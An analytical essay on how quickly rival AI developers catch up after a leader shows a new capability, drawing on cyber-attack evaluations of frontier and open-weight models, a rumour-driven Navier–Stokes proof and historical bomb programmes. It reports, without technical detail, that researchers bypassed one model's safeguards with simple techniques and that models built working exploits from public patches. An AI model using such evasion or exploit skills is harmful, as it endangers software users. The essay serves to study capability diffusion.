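OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April 2026, at most 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

In February AISI had estimated how quickly the best models were improving, using what it calls a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that leaving out any single model changed this estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. AISI couldn't tell how far above, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time,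 and GPT-5.5 completed five every time.

Whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good depends partly on the version of Mythos Preview. AISI first tested an early version, which completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI counted three for GPT-5.5 as well, though an earlier Digital Today report said two. The version that Anthropic's partners received completed the range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, a simulated attack on industrial controls, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed that range.

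Three successes against six is weak evidence of a difference, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Benchmarks provide clearer evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in developing exploits (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). By that measure, OpenAI was perhaps four months of ordinary progress behind, even though it released its model in the same month.

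The announcement can't have caused GPT-5.5's jump. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a new training run takes three months, and OpenAI also had to test the model before releasing it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says Anthropic's draft announcement leaked two weeks early, but that would have given OpenAI only about two more weeks. A company can do some fine-tuning in a few weeks, as DeepSeek's quick training of R1 shows, but OpenAI could hardly have seen the news, decided to respond, built new training tasks and gained this much in that time. The announcement may have affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 or how it described the model.

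Some reports had put OpenAI about six months behind Anthropic. They may have compared a model Anthropic had just revealed with one OpenAI had released months earlier, without information on what OpenAI had in training.

A common cause is much more plausible, because Mythos Preview's attack skills came from general improvements. Digital Today reports AISI as saying that if better reasoning and autonomy were producing such skills, several developers' models might soon have them. METR's figures for ordinary software tasks also fit this explanation, since AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from them, close to its own figure for cyberattacks.

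### From June to December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | What testers or the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a later version |
| April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Completed it in 3 of 10 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Modestly better than Mythos Preview |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | Step 11 on average, 24% on ExploitBench |
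| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Step 17 on average, one completion in 10, 32% on ExploitBench |
| By August | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% on CyberGym, level with Mythos 5 |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 54.4% on ExploitBench |

Anthropic's next step, Mythos 5, was smaller than the jump in April. On end-to-end attack exercises made by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8, a generally available model, in 16.6%. By late July, AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but that test may be too easy to separate them.

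In a July report, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Two months later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run). A follower that already has a good base model can therefore improve a great deal within a few months.

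The ExploitBench scores of 24% and 54.4% come from different testers, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. A comparison by a single tester, Japan's AI safety institute, found a difference in the same direction. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

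Unlike OpenAI in April, Zhipu had time to react to Mythos Preview. Four months passed between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the last two of them after GLM-5.2. Zhipu described GLM-5.3's cyber skills as emergent, meaning they appeared as a by-product of other training. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that Zhipu's staff collected other models' answers about cybersecurity before the release, unless those answers were of little use.

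By autumn, several American companies' models were close in general ability. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the proprietary models and Amazon Ergo about six. These general measures don't show whether the gap in attack skills had narrowed as much.

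### Checking Stamos's six months

On 7 April, the day Mythos Preview was announced, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, told Platformer that there were "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs. That would be around early October. He said every ransomware gang would then be able to find and use software flaws without leaving traces for the police.

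The timing was good, if anything slightly slow. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 after 129 days but held back the weights for another two weeks to complete safety checks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". "Like" may slightly overstate the similarity, since Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the same tests as showing that GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

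Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger of an open-weight competitor, but others found similar abilities. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of Firefox. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to identify the flaws they repaired and build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. The computing cost about $1,000. A published fix shows an attacker where to look, so the task was easier than finding an unknown flaw.

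Stamos's forecast is harder to judge if we take "bug finding" literally, because open models may already have been fairly good at it in April. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The large advance was in turning flaws into working attacks, where GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5.

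It is not yet clear whether the prediction about criminals was right. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month after its release. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it. More disclosures may mean that attackers are finding more flaws, but defenders who use the same models to look for flaws also produce more disclosures.

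### How a shared trend shortens the lag

A lag of six months or less might seem too short for followers to have managed alone, but a common cause could account for it. A shrinking lag isn't good evidence of acceleration either. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

follower's horizon ÷ leader's horizon = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a follower six to ten months behind can handle tasks 42% to 59% as long as the leader can. With the later estimate of 4.7 months, a follower four to seven months behind can handle tasks 36% to 55% as long. The lag has shrunk by about a third, but the follower is no closer to the leader in ability, because both are improving faster and the same difference in ability takes fewer months to cover.

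This comparison is approximate: AISI fitted the 4.7-month rate to the whole period since late 2024, so the two doubling times don't neatly describe 2025 and 2026. But the comparison shows that the gap AISI measured could have narrowed without any change in how much followers learn from leaders.

One calculation seems to favour the view that followers sped up. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the old trend. A follower that was four to seven months behind that trend and kept its earlier pace would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, and so would have caught up between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026, seven to ten months sooner.

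Some of that difference may be real acceleration, through Zhipu's harvesting of answers or a decision to put more work into cyber skills. But all developers may have started improving faster, as GPT-5.5 suggests. If they all began improving twice as fast in April, those 11 to 14 months of progress would take five and a half to seven months, and the follower would catch up between late September and early November. A shared change could therefore explain most of GLM-5.3's early arrival. The rest is within the uncertainty about how far ahead Mythos Preview was and how closely GLM-5.3 matched it. The same difficulty arises in the hazard-rate model, where the success of a follower already at full effort would look like a response to the news.

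### Do developers respond to stronger rivals?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for signs that followers were catching up with leaders in a much larger set of models. They used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

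For their main test they took 12 developers and 106 occasions on which one of them replaced its top-rated model. They compared the old and new models in eight categories, which gave 848 observations, and fitted the equation

improvement = *β* × (best rival's rating − developer's old rating) + averages

The averages adjust for how much each developer usually improves in a category and how much all developers improved in it that quarter. Raman and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.48 (standard error 0.117). If a developer trails the best rival by 30 points in mathematics and by 10 in creative writing, its next model should gain about 9.6 points more in mathematics than in creative writing, other things being equal.

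Random error in the ratings could produce some of this rebound. If voters happen to underrate the old model, both its gap and the improvement that follows look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves, which gave a false *β* of about 0.10, so voting noise can't account for the whole result. Comparing each developer with its own average over roughly nine releases can also exaggerate the rebound, a known problem with short series.

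A developer can trail because its own model is weak or because a rival's is strong. These have different implications, and only a response to the rival's strength would suggest that leaders pull followers along. If the gap itself drove improvement, we could rewrite the equation as

new rating = 0.52 × old rating + 0.48 × rival's rating + averages

Raman and colleagues estimated the two effects separately and got 0.363 for the old rating and −0.078 for the rival's (standard error 0.116, 95% interval about −0.31 to 0.15). A rival that is 10 points stronger therefore predicts anything from 3.1 points less to 1.5 points more in the developer's next model. The 4.8 points expected from simple catch-up are well outside that range. Developers were mostly recovering in areas where their previous model had been weak, whether or not a rival was unusually strong there.

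This is weak evidence that announcements don't accelerate followers, because of the timing of the ratings. Raman and colleagues took the rival's rating from just before the developer's new model came out. By then the developer had finished most of the training, so a rival that had surged ahead a few weeks earlier could not have influenced it. A better test would use the rival's rating from several months before the release.

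Chat ratings are also a poor measure of dangerous skills. The eight categories are coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English, and none tests whether a model can break into a network. Voters can see whether an answer reads well, but they don't watch the model work on a target for hours. They may also reward style, as crowd workers did when they gave high ratings to imitations of ChatGPT even though the models had gained no general ability. And public voters never rate a model that only selected partners can use, such as Mythos Preview.

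Raman and colleagues find that the field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the best model and the tenth-best fell by 53%, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth fell by 66%. They explain this by a combination of competition and diminishing returns, since the same effort improves a developer's model more where it is weak than where it is already strong. Neither requires followers to learn anything from the leader. The researchers say their results don't establish a cause, because competition and model development change together and one can't tell from the ratings which is responsible for the other.

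### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would compare a follower's progress in the announced skill with its progress in other skills, before and after the trigger event. Better chips and bigger budgets should speed up most skills, while news about exploits should mainly speed up work on exploits. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = change in monthly progress in the announced skill − change in monthly progress in other skills

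Suppose a follower gains 3 points a month on exploit tests before the announcement and 7 a month afterwards, while its gains on tests of other skills rise from 4 points a month to 6. The monthly gain has risen by 4 points on exploits and by 2 on other skills, so the estimated effect of the announcement is 2 points a month. Without it, the follower would presumably have gained 5 points a month on exploits. If the follower was 35 points short of the threshold, it now needs five months instead of seven, an acceleration of two months.

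It is hard to choose a comparison skill. Progress in programming has most of the same causes as progress in exploit development, so it is a good guide to how exploit development would have advanced without the news. But a developer that wants better attack skills may work on programming to get them, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. The news is less likely to speed up progress in mathematics, but that progress may not have all the causes that programming and exploit development share. Researchers could repeat the comparison with several skills and see how much the result changes.

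A common cause may also improve one skill more than others. If every developer discovered in early 2026 that longer reinforcement learning on code helps especially with exploits, exploit scores would rise faster than other scores at all of them, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the difference to the announcement. They could check for this with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI trained it before the announcement. They could measure how much more its exploit skills had improved than its other skills and subtract a similar amount from the estimates for later followers.

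To find out whether an announcement speeds up other developers' progress, researchers would need to run the same tests on model versions from well before and well after it, using tests hard enough to challenge the newest models. Public releases are too infrequent for this, since a developer may release only two or three major models in a year. Dated internal versions would be much better. They would also show whether progress had already sped up before the announcement, and if it had, that would count against the announcement as the cause. The study should also include several announcements involving different skills, because a single announcement can coincide with new chips or a new base model.

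The published scores allow only a crude comparison of exploit and coding gains. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 by 50% on Zhipu's own coding test, while Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's exploit skills had more than doubled. Percentage gains on two different scales aren't comparable, so this is only weak evidence that Zhipu worked specifically on exploits, or that exploit skills benefited more than coding. Both figures also come from after April. Without similar scores for Zhipu's models from before the announcement, we can't tell whether their exploit skills had already been improving faster than their coding.

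## When the only news is that it can be done: atomic weapons, mathematics and cryptography

A developer that releases a model gives its rivals news, outputs and often some hints about the method together, so benchmark scores can't show how much the news alone helped them. In a few other cases, followers learned that something had been done and at least a little more, but not much. These cases suggest that such news can change people's priorities within days, especially if they already have most of what they need to act on it. It is harder to tell how much sooner the followers succeeded because of it.

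### Heisenberg's week at Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, whose leading figure was the physicist Werner Heisenberg. On 6 August they heard on BBC radio that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. According to *Bomb Apologetics*, a 1995 article in Physics Today, they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, and the news astounded them.

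Heisenberg at first doubted that the Americans had used uranium at all. That night he explained to the chemist Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, why he had thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions easily. A large explosion has to split about 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission sets off two more, that takes about 80 doublings. A neutron travels roughly 6 cm between collisions and changes direction each time, so after 80 steps its typical distance from the start is

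6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg concluded that a bomb needed a sphere of uranium about 54 cm in radius, which would weigh more than ten tonnes. But a chain reaction grows as long as fission produces neutrons faster than they escape, so a bomb can lose many neutrons and still explode. About 50 kg of pure uranium-235 is enough, or less if a surrounding layer reflects some neutrons back.

On 14 August, eight days after the news, Heisenberg gave the others a largely correct lecture on the theory of the bomb.

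Historians and physicists still argue about what Heisenberg knew before the news of Hiroshima. His report to German Army Ordnance in 1939–40 has many equations about reactors but no derivation for a bomb, although he could easily have produced one. Klaus Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, maintains that he had concluded a bomb was possible in principle but far too expensive to build during the war. In Gottstein's account, Heisenberg chose not to calculate a precise critical mass and was relieved to be spared a moral decision. *Bomb Apologetics* instead describes the internees' talk of having kept the bomb from Hitler as a self-serving story they came up with after the news.

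The recordings are better evidence than anything the Germans wrote later. The New York Review of Books, which published an edited version, points out that the previously available German testimony dated from well after the events. But the recordings can't fully settle the argument, because on the first evening a man who had never done the calculation might sound much like one who had done it badly.

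If Gottstein is right, Heisenberg could have worked out the theory years earlier, and Hiroshima gave him a reason to do it. If Heisenberg had been mistaken, he could also infer from the news that his estimate of the uranium-235 needed was probably far too high, since he doubted that anyone could have separated so much of it in pure form. In both cases he already knew the physics, and the news affected which problem he worked on and perhaps which answers he was willing to believe.

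The internees also heard more than the fact that an atomic bomb could be built. The American announcement gave the bomb's power and the project's enormous cost, and the internees had a week of newspapers before the lecture. In a transcript extract from Atomic Archive, the physicist Horst Korsching concludes from the first report that the Americans can cooperate "on a tremendous scale", which he thought would have been impossible in Germany.

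Farm Hall shows how quickly an expert can correct a theory, but the theory was a very small part of building a bomb. The American project had employed more than 100,000 people, most of them to build and run the plants that made the explosive material. Heisenberg's corrected theory might have kept a German bomb project from giving up too early, but the project would still have had to build the plants.

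### What Soviet leaders knew before Hiroshima

The Soviet Union did build a bomb, and its leaders had known about the American project for years before Hiroshima. One early clue was that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed this and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway's study of the Soviet programme. The secrecy had itself revealed information, as Bostrom warned it can, though Flerov could infer only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, not that they would succeed.

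Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Holloway thinks the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in the British government. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that for a couple of years most of what the Soviets knew about the American project came through Britain, because Britain and the United States had partly merged their programmes.

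The Soviet project started small during the war under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who saw material stolen by spies but couldn't tell his colleagues where it came from. According to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's book, he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and the other physicists investigated them independently. This protected the spies but gave up some of the time the information might have saved.

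Stalin, his foreign minister Molotov and the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria were well informed but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test their first bomb in July 1945. According to a KGB officer whom Holloway cites, one reason was that Beria distrusted the intelligence. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government issued a decree that greatly expanded the project and put Beria in charge. In January 1946 Stalin summoned Kurchatov to discuss it in person. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

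The Soviet response to Hiroshima is probably the best historical evidence for the existence-proof effect. Soviet leaders had the same spies before and after the bombing, and what those spies told them about the technology hardly changed in two weeks, but the leaders became much more willing to spend on it. GPT-3 seems to have had a similar but much smaller effect at DeepMind, where it added urgency to work that had already begun.

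However, Stalin had other reasons to act in August 1945. The war was ending, which freed people and factories. The United States had also shown that it would use the bomb, and a government may rush to match an enemy's weapon even if it never doubted that the weapon could work. If the Americans had only shown that a bomb could work, and nobody could build more than one, the Soviet response might have been much slower. AI developers also respond to both evidence of feasibility and a rival's advantage, though they usually fear losing customers rather than losing a war.

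### How many years the Soviet Union saved

The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. If so, without the spies the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in about 1951 instead of 1949. Their clearest contribution was the bomb's design. A review titled *Stalin and the Bomb* describes the 1949 bomb as a test of Klaus Fuchs's recipe for plutonium implosion. In this method, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans developed it.

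The estimate is plausible but rough. A bomb design is useless without plutonium, and making plutonium requires uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union. If the physicists could have worked out implosion while they waited for the plutonium, the stolen design saved less time than it seems to have. Its main benefit may have been confidence, because Kurchatov knew that a bomb of this design had exploded.

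The Smyth Report, an official American history of the project, came out less than a week after Hiroshima. It explained the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium but left out implosion. Spies had probably already given Moscow much of this information, so crediting both sources with it would count it twice. But Kurchatov could share the report openly with colleagues, which he couldn't do with stolen papers. Any time the report saved probably came from this open sharing and from confirming that the spies had told the truth, and I would expect the saving to be months rather than years.

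The time that the news of Hiroshima saved the Soviet project depends on how long Stalin would otherwise have waited before giving it priority. The news saved up to a year if the spies' reports would have persuaded him a year later, or up to three if he would have distrusted them until 1948. Both figures are hypothetical, and the true one would be lower if the uranium shortage would have delayed the project anyway.

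These savings also can't be added together. Before August 1945 the spies' information led only to a small project, because Soviet leaders didn't act on most of it. Hiroshima made Stalin and Beria take the information seriously, so the two years credited to espionage were partly due to the bombing. Rivals that have long had hints about a leading AI developer's methods might likewise make little use of them until that developer shows that the methods work.

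### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

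OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August, and it was already better at mathematics than any earlier model. The rumour and the model's results prompted OpenAI to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The first agents (copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages) were running within about a day.

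OpenAI assigned different groups of agents to different versions of each problem. It also gave them easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start.

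The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. It was wrong, because the pair had proved blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth outside force, which is not a Millennium problem. OpenAI says it learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. It had been reacting to a result the pair had not proved. Because a follower's effort depends on whether it believes the news, a false claim to have crossed a dangerous threshold could set off real work towards it.

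### Two accounts of what OpenAI learned

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned more than the rumour. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses a smooth outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing it. Buckmaster wrote in a public statement, "When I heard 'forced,' it was a bright red flag." Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to forcing after hearing of the pair's work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* adds that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project, and asked whether OpenAI had trained on them but got no answer. Buckmaster has not seen how OpenAI's model worked and says, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

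OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also points out that its Euler proof, unlike theirs, needs no outside force. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, according to Scientific American.

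The case would be evidence of something different under each explanation.

| Explanation | What OpenAI got from the pair | What the case would show |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour prompted the work | A mistaken belief that somebody had succeeded | News alone can start an expensive effort within a day |
| Somebody also passed on the approach | A hint to try a smooth force | A small leak can narrow the search for a method |
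| Their Codex drafts helped train the model | Parts of an unpublished argument | A developer can gain from its customers' work |
| Both teams used the same published research | Nothing about the method | A common cause can lead two teams to one approach |

These explanations can overlap. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's public work, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Two of the official problem's four versions allow a smooth force, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four. If so, some agents would have looked at forcing even without a leak. This makes the shared approach weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster suggests, but doesn't rule one out.

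Both sides' accounts show that the rumour influenced when OpenAI began its work, whatever else the company had heard. Buckmaster says the people at OpenAI eventually accepted that they had sent their first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour may still have sped up the proof only slightly. OpenAI had a new model that was unusually good at mathematics and would surely have tried it on famous problems soon. If it would otherwise have started three weeks later and needed the same 88 hours, the rumour brought the proof forward by three weeks. OpenAI had initially spread its agents across several problems, and the success on the Euler equations did more than the rumour to concentrate its effort on Navier–Stokes.

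The news may have had a larger effect on the budget. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". In a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. At $15 million per attempt, a company that gives itself a 5% chance of success would expect to pay $300 million per solution. After hearing that another company had succeeded, it might put its chance at 50%, which would lower the expected cost to $30 million.

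OpenAI was also unusually well prepared to follow. It already had the model, the chips and a system for running thousands of agents, so it needed little more than a reason to start. Soviet leaders responded to Hiroshima within two weeks but needed four years to build reactors and factories. AI developers that learn of a new capability fall somewhere between the two. If their existing model can already do the task with enough computing time, the leader might lose its whole advantage within a few days of a rumour. If they have to train a new base model first, the rumour only prompts them to begin that work.

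### When a rumour is enough to find a flaw

In software attacks, a rumour can sometimes be almost as useful as the details. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an account of someone using AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch was available, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Willison identifies the source as Anil Madhavapeddy and compares the case to Navier–Stokes, since in both a person who hears that an answer exists can set agents to look for it.

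Madhavapeddy knew both that there was something to find and roughly where to look, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two. A rumour that a particular program has a serious flaw may narrow the search from thousands of programs to one. News that Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system and browser narrowed it much less, because any large program probably has some. This is also a single anecdote, and people are unlikely to write about rumours that led their agents nowhere.

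A controlled experiment could measure how much it helps to know only that a flaw exists. Researchers would take programs with known but unpublished flaws and tell half the agents, chosen at random, that each program had a flaw. The other half would get the same instructions without that sentence. If every agent had the same budget, the difference in success rates would show whether the news improves the search itself. If agents could instead decide when to stop, the experiment would also show the effect of searching for longer, which seems to have mattered more in the historical cases. Some agents should get the same message about programs with no known flaw, to measure how much effort a false rumour wastes.

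Such an experiment needn't be large. If agents found the flaw in 20% of attempts without the news and 30% with it, about 290 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI agents are also much better subjects than mathematicians, because an agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

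Even so, a rival could learn several things from the statement. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so attackers needn't depend on one company's faulty software. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so a rival can rule out both as places to look. And because two companies succeeded, a third has more reason to think its own models could succeed too, though it can't be sure, since both companies used models stronger than anything on sale.

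The companies had a good reason to reveal this much: they want everyone to move to the post-quantum standards quickly, and it is hard to persuade thousands of organisations to do expensive work without telling them why. Both companies are bringing their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but that "American labs are not the only research labs". The warning gives defenders extra time and does little harm if others were likely to find the weaknesses soon anyway. Otherwise, it may lead somebody to start looking for them.

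The two discoveries seem to have a common cause, since both companies had increasingly capable models and were testing them on cryptography. But one company could have made its discovery "separately" and still have heard about the other's progress. In September, a rumour about an Anthropic employee's mathematics had reached OpenAI and changed what it worked on. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell which company was first, how long the other took, or whether a similar rumour played a part.

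By announcing the weaknesses and withholding the methods, the companies showed that they consider the methods more dangerous than the news. They may be right, but their choice isn't evidence of how much the news or the methods would help a rival. They also withheld the dates, which is more curious, and didn't explain why. A rival could perhaps use the dates to work out which generation of models was good enough, and so whether its own models are. The reason may also be more ordinary, such as the wishes of the American government, which the companies consulted about what to disclose and when.

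### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic had made a similar choice a month earlier, when it redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Rivals still learned the main result. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. A developer that doubted that AI could speed up its research this much now has a reason to invest in it. It can also get a few hints from what Anthropic left unredacted. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) mentions a researcher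 who told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, defended the redactions in a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White described the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could speed up other developers. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

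Anthropic could be wrong about how much the information would help rivals, who might already know it or might lack the models needed to use it. An evaluator with similar access to several developers could check whether rivals already know it by comparing what Anthropic removed with what the other developers already do.
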